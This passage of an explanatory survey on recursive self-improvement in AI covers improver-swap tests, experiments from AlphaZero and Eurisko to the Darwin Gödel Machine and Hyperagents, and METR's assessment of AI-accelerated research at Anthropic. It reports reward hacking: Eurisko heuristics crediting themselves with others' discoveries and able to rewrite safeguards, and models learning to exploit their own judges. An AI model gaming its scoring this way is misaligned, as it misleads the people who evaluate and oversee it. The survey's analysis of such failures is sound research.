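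New tasks don't help if the grader repeats old mistakes. If one language model judged the candidates during the run and a similar model judges the final system, both may give high scores to answers that sound right but are wrong. If the system learned to exploit this and the first judge now overrates it by 20 points more than before, a final judge with half that bias will overstate the gain by 10 points. In one experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model's pass rate with its own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were exactly correct stayed at 20%. A program that checks answers, or experts who took no part in the development, can grade the system independently.

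The starting systems in a test of the improver should be unfamiliar too. An improver that has spent five generations on coding agents may have learned a few tricks that work only on them. If the older and newer improvers also work on a weather model or a robot's control program, the results will show whether the newer one has learned something more general. A narrow result can still count as strong self-improvement. A coding agent that has become 2.5 times as good at improving coding agents has become better at improving systems like itself.

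Most current tests also use only targets that a machine can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that 69% of 45 recent systems improved themselves against such targets, which include test suites and exact answers. Salvaggio objects that success on these tasks doesn't show that a system has the other abilities self-improvement needs. He describes an experiment from summer 2026 that gave AI agents research questions from papers that researchers had submitted to a conference but not yet published. The agents designed and ran their own studies, which the human researchers graded. The agents handled the engineering but did not change course when an approach was obviously failing. Newer models may do better, but a swap that uses only checkable tasks can't show whether an improver has become better at choosing what to investigate.

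### Several generations

One run of five generations may just have been lucky, so experimenters should repeat the whole process from the beginning. Testing the same final system again doesn't replace this, because it measures only the noise in the test. Only 22% of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more complete runs.

Including the improvers from every generation in the swap can also show whether the gains compound. On the same starting system, a line of improvers that gets 20% better each generation would add 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9, 8.3 and 10 points. Another line might add 4, 8, 9.5, 10, 10 and 10. Swapping only the original and the fifth successor would give the same result for both lines, even though the second stopped improving after three generations. Both lines show strong self-improvement over the whole period, but only the first shows compounding.

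Chen, Zhu and Zheng want researchers who claim that improvement compounds to name the quantity that is supposed to grow. An improver's advantage in points might grow while its gain per dollar shrinks, if each generation costs much more than the last.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes a test of whether what a system learned from one improvement caused the next. An updated improver revises itself twice, once with everything it has learned and once with only its earlier knowledge. Each resulting improver then revises a learning procedure, and fresh robots try out the revised procedures. The improver made with the new knowledge has to outperform both the one made without it and the improver that produced them. The test works if the experimenters can withhold the new knowledge without changing anything else, for example by restoring an old memory file. This would be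 much harder if the knowledge were stored in a model's weights.

### What more common evidence can show

Few researchers run swaps, so most claims of self-improvement depend on weaker evidence. Rising scores are the most common kind, and chance alone can produce them. Suppose a program tests 99 changes to itself, none of which makes any difference, and accepts any change that beats the best score so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that it will accept about four on average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reported gain will average about 5 points, but the gain on fresh tasks will average zero. Researchers can measure this effect by running the same process with shuffled feedback, but only 19% of the 90 studies had such a control.

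AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposed rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two further runs. These counts alone would be weak evidence, but Srikanth and colleagues also found gains on four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites. Those gains show that the system got better at its tasks, but not that its improver got better, because a fixed improver can produce the same result.

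A weak process can produce accelerating scores if its later problems are easier or if it gets more compute in each round. If a system changes the judge that scores it, scores from different rounds aren't on the same scale, and they may rise only because the judge now gives higher scores for the same work. Accelerating scores are therefore poor evidence for strong self-improvement, and slowing scores are no better as evidence against it.

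The share of code that AI writes measures who does the work. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code in 2026, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool, while code output per person rose to eight times its earlier level. These figures show that AI has taken over a large part of one job, but not that research is eight times as fast. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time, and AI does 80% of it without adding any time for checking, the researcher saves 32% of the time and gets about 1.5 times as much done. That gain could also be a one-time improvement that doesn't lead to further gains.

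Staff surveys cover more of the job. They can show where people find AI useful and which work they still have to do themselves, such as choosing research directions. However, staff who report that AI has made them several times faster can only estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. They may also have chosen different work because AI made it easy.

A company could find out more by adapting the improver swap. It could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using last year's model or this year's, and give every team the same compute and the same training program to improve. If the teams with the newer model produced larger gains, the company's own AI would have made its research more productive. Outside assessors such as METR usually can't arrange such an experiment, so they have to estimate the effect from benchmark trends and whatever evidence a company provides.

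Yampolskiy treats a completely different algorithm as a sign of strong self-improvement, but this evidence is also weaker than it seems. AIDE₀, the first agent in AIDE²'s main run, always built on its best solution so far. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a different one on the best solution. This is a new search algorithm, but the improver that found it did not change during the run.

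The table lists the level that each observation supports, provided that the system boundary stays the same throughout.

| Observation | Level it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The system's code changes between generations | Self-modification | Whether anything got better |
| A new algorithm replaces the old one | Self-modification, or weak self-improvement if it also does better on unseen tasks | Whether the new algorithm improves the improver |
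| Scores rise on the tasks used to choose changes | None by itself | Whether the gain is luck or benchmark gaming |
| Scores rise on unseen tasks with a fixed budget | Weak | Whether the improver changed |
| Scores accelerate on unseen tasks with a fixed budget | Weak | Whether the improver got better or the problems got easier |
| AI writes most of a company's code | None by itself | Whether research became more productive |
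| Staff report that AI makes them much faster | None by itself, though it is a reason to test for strong | How fast they would have been without AI |
| A run with a changing improver beats one with a frozen improver | Suggests strong | Whether the later improver would win from the same start |
| A later improver wins a swap with matched resources and unseen tasks | Strong, for that kind of starting system | Whether the result holds in other domains and in new runs |
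| Later improvers win swaps in several domains and in repeated runs | Strong, more generally | Whether the improver will keep getting better |
| The improver's advantage grows over several generations of swaps | Strong, with compounding over the generations tested | How long the growth will last |

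## Experiments with self-improving programs

Most experiments so far provide only the weaker kinds of evidence in that table. In the simpler ones, people write the improver and leave it unchanged while it improves something else. Others let a program edit part of its own improver.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in December 2017, shows how far a fixed improver can take a system. It starts with the rules of a board game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search uses these estimates to explore several hundred continuations, so it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays against itself this way, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the search's choices and the game's final result, so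 that a better network guides later searches.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training in which 5,000 specialised chips produced its practice games. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. The same method produced superhuman play at Go. But people designed the learning algorithm and it never changed, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note in *Hyperagents* (2026).

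By that standard, AlphaZero is an example of weak self-improvement, like Samuel's checkers program. The classification is slightly less clear if the network counts as part of the improver, because a stronger network also plays more instructive practice games. A new network would probably learn faster from AlphaZero's late games than from its early ones. Even so, no part of the system got better at devising ways to learn, and its gains slowed as training went on.

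AlphaZero could learn reliably from its own games because the rules determine who won. A language model that judges its own essay has no comparable external check on whether its judgment is right.

### Models that revise their own answers

In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a language model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, all with the same weights. The gains soon level off, as they do with other forms of self-correction. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models failed to correct their reasoning even when told where the error was.

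A model often lacks the knowledge to recognise its own mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and when it reviews its work, it fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains six correct answers and loses seven, which leaves 69. If it keeps reviewing at these rates, its score settles at about 67, where the repairs and new errors balance. If an outside check stopped it from changing correct answers, its score would rise to 76 after one round and about 81 after two, and would keep rising until only questions beyond its ability remained.

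Some kinds of revision help. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. The models tended to rewrite a draft in their own preferred style instead of correcting its errors. Revision without outside help also helps somewhat when a model can check its answer against an explicit rule, such as a word limit.

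Most newer systems use outside evidence to revise their output. Liu and colleagues list programs that consult a search engine, run the code they have written, or use the interpreter's error messages to fix it. This makes revision more reliable, but the gains last only for the current task.

### Training on a model's own output

A model can keep its gains by training on its own output, which changes its weights. STaR, a 2022 method, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers. It keeps the reasoning that leads to the right answer, trains the model on it, and repeats. The method relies heavily on the known answers. In self-rewarding methods, the model also scores its own output, and it can learn to write the kind of output it overrates.

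Training on unchecked output can also cause model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety of the original data, starting with the rarest material. If an expression appears in one text in every 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 texts by the current model, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. In that case, neither the next model nor its successors can learn the expression. A larger sample is more likely to include this expression but can still miss ones that are much rarer. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of unchecked output stopped larger training sets from helping.

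AlphaZero trained entirely on its own games and did not collapse, so training on one's own output can't be the only cause of collapse. The rules determined the result of each game, which gave the network information it did not already have, while a model trained on its own unchecked text gets no comparable information.

In 2025, several groups showed that language models could make large gains when a computer checked their answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

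*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. During training, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later estimated that this stage cost about $200,000, not counting the model it started from.

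Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if its 16 answers are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and the hardest problems may never become useful.

Two other systems from 2025 try to avoid this by writing their own problems. In Absolute Zero, the model proposes programming tasks that it can solve only some of the time, and a Python interpreter checks both the tasks and the answers. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them, and the solver's most common answer is treated as correct. As the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Both systems can produce new problems indefinitely, but only Absolute Zero has a way of checking answers that stays reliable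 as the problems get harder.

In the papers that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed, self-improvement works best with formal proof checkers and worst when a model judges itself. Checkable rewards have therefore made weak self-improvement much more powerful, mainly in mathematics and programming. A model trained this way may also write better code for AI research, but its training rule is still the one its developers wrote.

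### Eurisko

The first well-known program that could edit part of its own improver was Lenat's Eurisko, from the late 1970s and early 1980s. Lenat's earlier program AM had used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to invent mathematical concepts. It did well at first, but stopped finding worthwhile concepts as it moved away from the elementary mathematics Lenat had written the rules for, because it could not write new rules for the new concepts.

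Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as everything else it worked on, with separate entries for when to use each one, what it did and how valuable it had been. A heuristic could therefore work on other heuristics and on itself. For example, one could identify a rule that was often useful but sometimes wasteful, and write a narrower version of it.

Lenat's best-known success came in 1981, when he used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game *Traveller*. The program fought simulated battles overnight, and Lenat discarded its poor ideas in the morning. Their fleet of many small, slow, heavily armed ships won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and Eurisko won again. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

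Eurisko also produced heuristics that exploited its scoring. One reached nearly the highest possible value by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Because heuristics could access all of the program's code, they could also rewrite any ordinary safeguard. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not change it.

Eurisko stalled for a reason similar to AM's. Small changes to a heuristic often produced something meaningful only because Lenat had chosen a notation that suited the subject, and Eurisko was poor at inventing new notations. It also contained almost no knowledge about the world, so it could not identify which of its many possible changes made sense. Lenat concluded that a program first needed a huge store of common-sense knowledge, and in 1984 he began the Cyc project to build one by hand.

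Eurisko's later heuristics may have been better at finding heuristics, but Lenat did not report a controlled comparison with the early ones. He also weeded the program's results each morning, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the program. He didn't publish the source code, so other researchers could not repeat the work.

### STOP and the Self-Improving Coding Agent

Language models supplied much of the general knowledge that Eurisko lacked. In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues used one in STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. Its first improver is a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. STOP then runs the improver on itself:

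*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁)

Here *I* is the improver and *û* is the average score of the programs it produces across a set of tasks. STOP therefore selects an improver directly for how well it improves other programs. When GPT-4, a leading model of the time, proposed the changes, *û* rose over a few rounds, and the system wrote improvers that used established search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, *û* fell, so the same loop made the improver worse.

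The researchers also tested the original and improved improvers on five tasks not used during self-improvement, and the improved one generally did better. This was an early, small-scale version of an improver swap, so STOP gives some evidence of strong self-improvement at the level of the scaffold. The scoring rule and the limits on computing stayed fixed, and the tasks were small algorithmic puzzles. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider it full recursive self-improvement, because the language model's weights never changed.

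The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison published in April 2025, modifies a whole agent instead of one short program. It keeps an archive of its earlier versions and their results. In each round, the best version so far reads the archive, chooses an improvement and edits its own Python code. Half of a version's score comes from benchmark results, and the rest from cost and speed.

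The agent's success rate on a sample of real software problems rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. It began without a proper editing tool, and some of its largest gains came from writing one and from finding better ways to search code. The improved scaffold hardly changed its results on mathematics and science questions, because the underlying model was already good at these. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this "agent framework saturation" as the experiment's main negative result.

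The model's weights, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing the next version stayed fixed. Robeyns and colleagues did not test whether a late version is better at improving agents than the first.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) can return to any agent in its archive, because always editing the best version can lead to dead ends.

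The first agent has a language model, a tool for running commands and a basic tool for editing files. Each of the 80 iterations has four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record of failed tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

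The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen because it has no working children yet.

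In one run, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. In another, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which has exercises in several programming languages. The agents learned to view and edit individual lines instead of whole files, to try a task several times, and to have a model choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only the best agent would have discarded them.

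The most important comparison for strong self-improvement is with a version that had the same archive and number of iterations, but in which the original agent made every modification. The table's Polyglot scores are from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Improving agent held fixed | 39.0% | 28.0% |
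| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed improver produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so nearly two-thirds of the gain did not require a better improver. Its progress slowed early, and the other 11 points suggest that letting agents modify themselves helped. The version that always edits the best agent, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does, did little better than the fixed improver. Self-modification therefore seems to have helped much more when the system could return to older agents.

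The share of new agents that could still edit code reflects the improver's own work more directly. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the improver was fixed, which would make sense if later agents had become more careful programmers. But the share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did modify themselves, so it depends on which parents the system chooses as well as on which agent edits them.

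The comparison is suggestive, but the improvers in the two versions soon had different parents to work on, so it isn't an improver swap. The budgets also differed. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-improvement and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured variation between runs only on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With 200 test tasks, sampling alone would give the 11-point difference on SWE-bench a standard error of about 5 points.

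Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, gaining only about one point over the starting agent with each of two other models, perhaps because changes that suit one model's weaknesses do little for another.

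The weights, the benchmarks, the rule for choosing parents and the prompt for proposing features stayed fixed. The researchers assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at modifying itself, since both are programming tasks. This is reasonable, but fixing someone else's bug takes somewhat different skills from finding the best way to redesign an agent.

### Choosing an agent for its descendants

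The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, chooses parents by the promise of their whole line of descent. Its measure is clade metaproductivity, or CMP, which pools the results of an agent and all its descendants (a clade, in biology):

CMP(*a*) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

For example, agent A might pass 60 of 100 tests and its descendants 80 of 200, while agent B passes 50 of 100 and its descendants 130 of 200. A has the better score on its own, but its clade (A and its descendants) passes only 47% of its tests, compared with 60% for B's. HGM would usually extend B's line, but it adds some randomness so that it sometimes extends lines with few tests.

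Wang and colleagues reported that HGM raised the score on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. HGM's advantage in processor time is more convincing, since it used less than half as much. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew every agent's true CMP could act as a Gödel machine, but a real system can only estimate CMP from a limited number of tests.

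A high CMP suggests that an agent is good at modifying code to improve agents, but doesn't prove it. Its descendants may instead score well because they inherited a good scaffold or had plenty of room to improve. HGM keeps the weights, tests and selection rule fixed, and its headline results don't directly compare an early improver with a late one. A later system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, also lets an agent learn from another lineage. According to Zhou and colleagues, it compares how agents from two lineages handled the same task and uses the differences to guide changes.

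### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed prompt about programming determines how the system looks for its next improvement. Hyperagents removes this restriction. Its meta agent, which makes the modifications, can rewrite its own method of finding improvements as well as the task agent, which does the work.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the system five times for 100 iterations on two unrelated jobs: predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. A run used about 84 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. The table gives median scores on tasks not used in the search. For paper review, a score of 1 would mean perfect accuracy.

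| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent held fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The scores of zero make the gains look larger than they were. The starting agent could judge papers to some extent, but none of its answers counted because they were not in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The advantage over the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was also not statistically significant. In programming, Hyperagents did about as well as the original machine, which people had designed for programming.

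The researchers then tested the improver itself. They froze meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, then used them to improve a program that grades solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 iterations. Starting from the same task agent, the original meta agent produced a median gain of 0.0, while the evolved ones produced 0.620. Transferring only the evolved task agents gave 0.100.

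This test is close to a proper improver swap, and it shows that the later improvers were better at starting work in an unfamiliar field. They had developed tools for tracking results and a memory of what earlier changes had done, both useful for almost any job. Meta agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same test, so whatever they had learned about modifying programs in the earlier jobs did not carry over to grading.

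The evidence for lasting or compounding gains is much weaker. The full system ran on grading for 200 iterations, with self-modification allowed. It reached 0.640 starting from the evolved hyperagents and 0.610 starting from the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved improvers began with a large advantage, but the original system nearly caught up by improving itself on the new task. The format problem also affected this test, since it caused the starting grader to score zero. A swap that began with a working grader would show more clearly whether the evolved meta agents were also better at finding difficult improvements.

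In one such attempt without a comparison improver, an evolved meta agent started with a strong human-designed grader. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a useful gain but much smaller than the first one.

The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed throughout. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed, except in a small separate experiment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

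### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed test can limit a system's improvement, and some tasks, such as writing a research paper, have no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by evolving the evaluators along with the system. "Red Queen" refers to a theory in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

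The search runs in stages called epochs. Within each epoch, the same unchanged evaluator judges every agent, so that scores are comparable. Another evaluator replaces it in the next epoch if the new one does better on examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

On DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of long engineering tasks, the system evolved a code reviewer along with its programming agent. The agent passed 82.1% of tasks it had not seen, compared with 75.0% for a version that combined Hyperagents with HGM's selection method and kept its evaluator fixed. The two did about equally well at first, but the version with the fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents while the other kept improving. This supports the idea that a fixed test can limit a system's improvement, at least when the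 new evaluator adds useful information.

Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning-effort setting. With a simple scaffold, that model passed 68.8% of the tasks at low effort and 83.0% at high effort. The whole search therefore improved the low-effort agent about as much as letting the model think longer would have. The improved scaffold still helped at higher settings, where the model passed 85.7% of the tasks.

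In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from the fixed-evaluator version and 38.8% from the Red Queen system, which used nearly the same amount of search. Continuing to five times that amount added less than two percentage points. The panel included a reviewer that the system itself had evolved, and no people judged the papers, so the results are better evidence of the system's ability to satisfy AI reviewers than of the quality of its research.

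Changing the evaluator also corrected a bias. One evolved reviewer had accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as papers written by people. The system collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate. Iacob and colleagues chose this goal, so people still decided what a better reviewer should do.

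The model's weights, the examples with known answers and the program that runs the search stayed fixed. Letting the evaluator change led to better agents, but the main experiments did not test whether a late meta agent is better at improving agents than an early one.

### AlphaEvolve

The other systems in this group change their scaffolds but not the underlying model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved some of the programs that help to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. The models propose changes to a program, and AlphaEvolve tests each version automatically and keeps the promising ones as starting points for more changes. It can also revise some of the instructions it gives the models.

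AlphaEvolve made a program used to train Gemini 23% faster on average. The program multiplies large tables of numbers, which is much of the work of training, and the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

These gains feed back into the models that AlphaEvolve runs on, but the feedback is small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as the economists assumed in their model of AI research, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. A faster training program doesn't make the next Gemini better at finding improvements unless Google uses the saved computing power to make it more capable. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round of feedback takes months.

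Within a single AlphaEvolve run, the models' weights, the tests and the overall search procedure stay fixed. People choose the problems and decide which results to use. A newer Gemini would probably make AlphaEvolve better at improving programs, but most of that improvement would come from Google's other research. To measure how much AlphaEvolve's own contributions had added, DeepMind would need to compare a model trained with them to an otherwise identical one trained without them.

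## AI research done by AI: evidence from the companies

AlphaEvolve improves one program at a time, but AI companies now use their models in most of the work of building the next ones. This is the strongest real-world candidate for recursive self-improvement. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2026 it published figures on its use of Claude, and later let METR, the outside evaluator, spend eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up its research.

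### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

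The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes also depends on what counts as code. The company's leaders have said it is 90% or more, a figure that includes experimental code and scripts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked an earlier version of this claim and estimated the share of merged code at about 50% at the time. The figure was closer to 90% only if it included single-use scripts.

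Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code could mean for a researcher's total output. In a common economic model, output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6 if coding makes up 40% of the job. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If code and other work are harder to substitute for each other, extra code would be worth little. Researchers would then write eight times as much only if coding had become at least 23 times faster, which would also free a lot of time for other work. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

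In a March 2026 poll, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was a fourfold gain in productivity, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions how much such a survey can show. It asks Anthropic to publish its leaders' estimates of a precisely defined quantity and suggests that a third party do the interviews.

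Anthropic's tests of its models are more informative. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test resembles an improver swap, since an early and a late improver start from the same program, although Anthropic does not say whether they had equal time and compute. It also warns that the speedups depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should expect similar gains in real training.

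Anthropic also tested models' research judgment. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models may therefore be useful for catching mistakes without being better than the researchers at choosing a direction.

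In one project, Claude agents did nearly all of the research. They studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

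ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that by September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

These figures each describe part of the research. METR tried to measure its overall pace, and published the results on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees. METR interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the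 data.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from exam design and estimates each test's difficulty together with each model's ability. The version Anthropic used for Mythos Preview drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a set of online notes titled *Epoch AI*. Few benchmarks connect Anthropic's data with the public data, so AECI scores shouldn't be compared directly with the public index.

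METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which would make scores a poor basis for comparing them. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

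The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models make this hard to believe, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A lasting change in pace suggests that the process of finding ideas has changed, whereas a single jump could come from one good idea.

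Anthropic's models now get nearly full marks on many of AECI's benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same difficulty in METR's own tests of public models. Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR is uncertain how far its estimate applies outside well-specified tasks.

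### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

AI's 80% share of the acceleration is a smaller effect than it may sound. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, the company would then be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes progress about 60% faster.

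AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On three of four measures, the reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Developers changed several things at about the same time, including how much compute the models used to answer and how much they learned from trial and error. People could have made all these changes without help from AI.

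METR's figure of 80% is therefore the most important number in the assessment for deciding whether Anthropic is improving itself, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

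The public version contains little about what might slow the company down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Anthropic has itself described one bottleneck, which is that people could not review code fast enough once Claude was writing most of it. Claude now also checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

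METR also discloses limits on its independence. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they would with a normal study, though none of this suggests that the main estimate is wrong.

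### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. It has two conditions:

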